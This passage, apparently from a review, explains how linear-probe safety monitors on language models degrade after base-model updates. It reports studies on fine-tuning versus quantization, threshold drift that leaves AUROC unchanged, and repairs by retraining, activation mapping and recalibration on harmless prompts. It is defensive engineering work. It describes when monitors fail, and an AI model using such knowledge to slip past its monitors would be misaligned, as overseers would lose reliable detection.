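Maintenance may be the larger burden, because developers often update the base model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained linear probes on two language models to detect four things, such as harmful requests and private information, then updated the models and tested the unchanged probes. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found the same contrast between quantization and fine-tuning a model to refuse requests.

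The damage also depends on the label. Across all the updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes for private information, but in only 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information had usually moved to a different direction instead of disappearing.

Retraining needs labels, but Duan also tried a repair that uses only unlabelled prompts. It runs the same prompts through the old and new versions of the model and uses the pairs of activations to map the new ones back to the old. This repaired all 111 damaged probes in a targeted test, although recovering half the lost AUROC or raising the AUROC above 0.70 was enough to count as a repair.

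A probe can also keep its AUROC while its threshold stops working. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the base model with a newer public version. AUROC changed by at most 0.006 in 18 tests, but the false alarm rate rose or fell by at least a factor of two in 11 of them. In the worst case it rose from 1% to 15%.

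A small shift in the scores can cause this. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, the same threshold flags 15%. The harmful prompts' scores rise by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUROC don't change.

An engineer can correct this by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and moving the threshold to the score that only 1% of them exceed. This needs no new labels. In the nine tests of Shire and Kim's first phase, it brought the average false alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. Moving the threshold doesn't restore the share of harmful prompts that the probe catches, which an engineer can only check with labelled harmful prompts.

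Correctness probes are harder to maintain than these detectors because their labels can go out of date when the model is updated. A harmful request is still harmful after an update, but the updated model may correctly answer a question it used to get wrong. To recheck the probe or its threshold, an engineer has to collect and mark new answers. Marking is easy for exam questions with an answer key, but longer free-text answers may need a person or another model to mark them.
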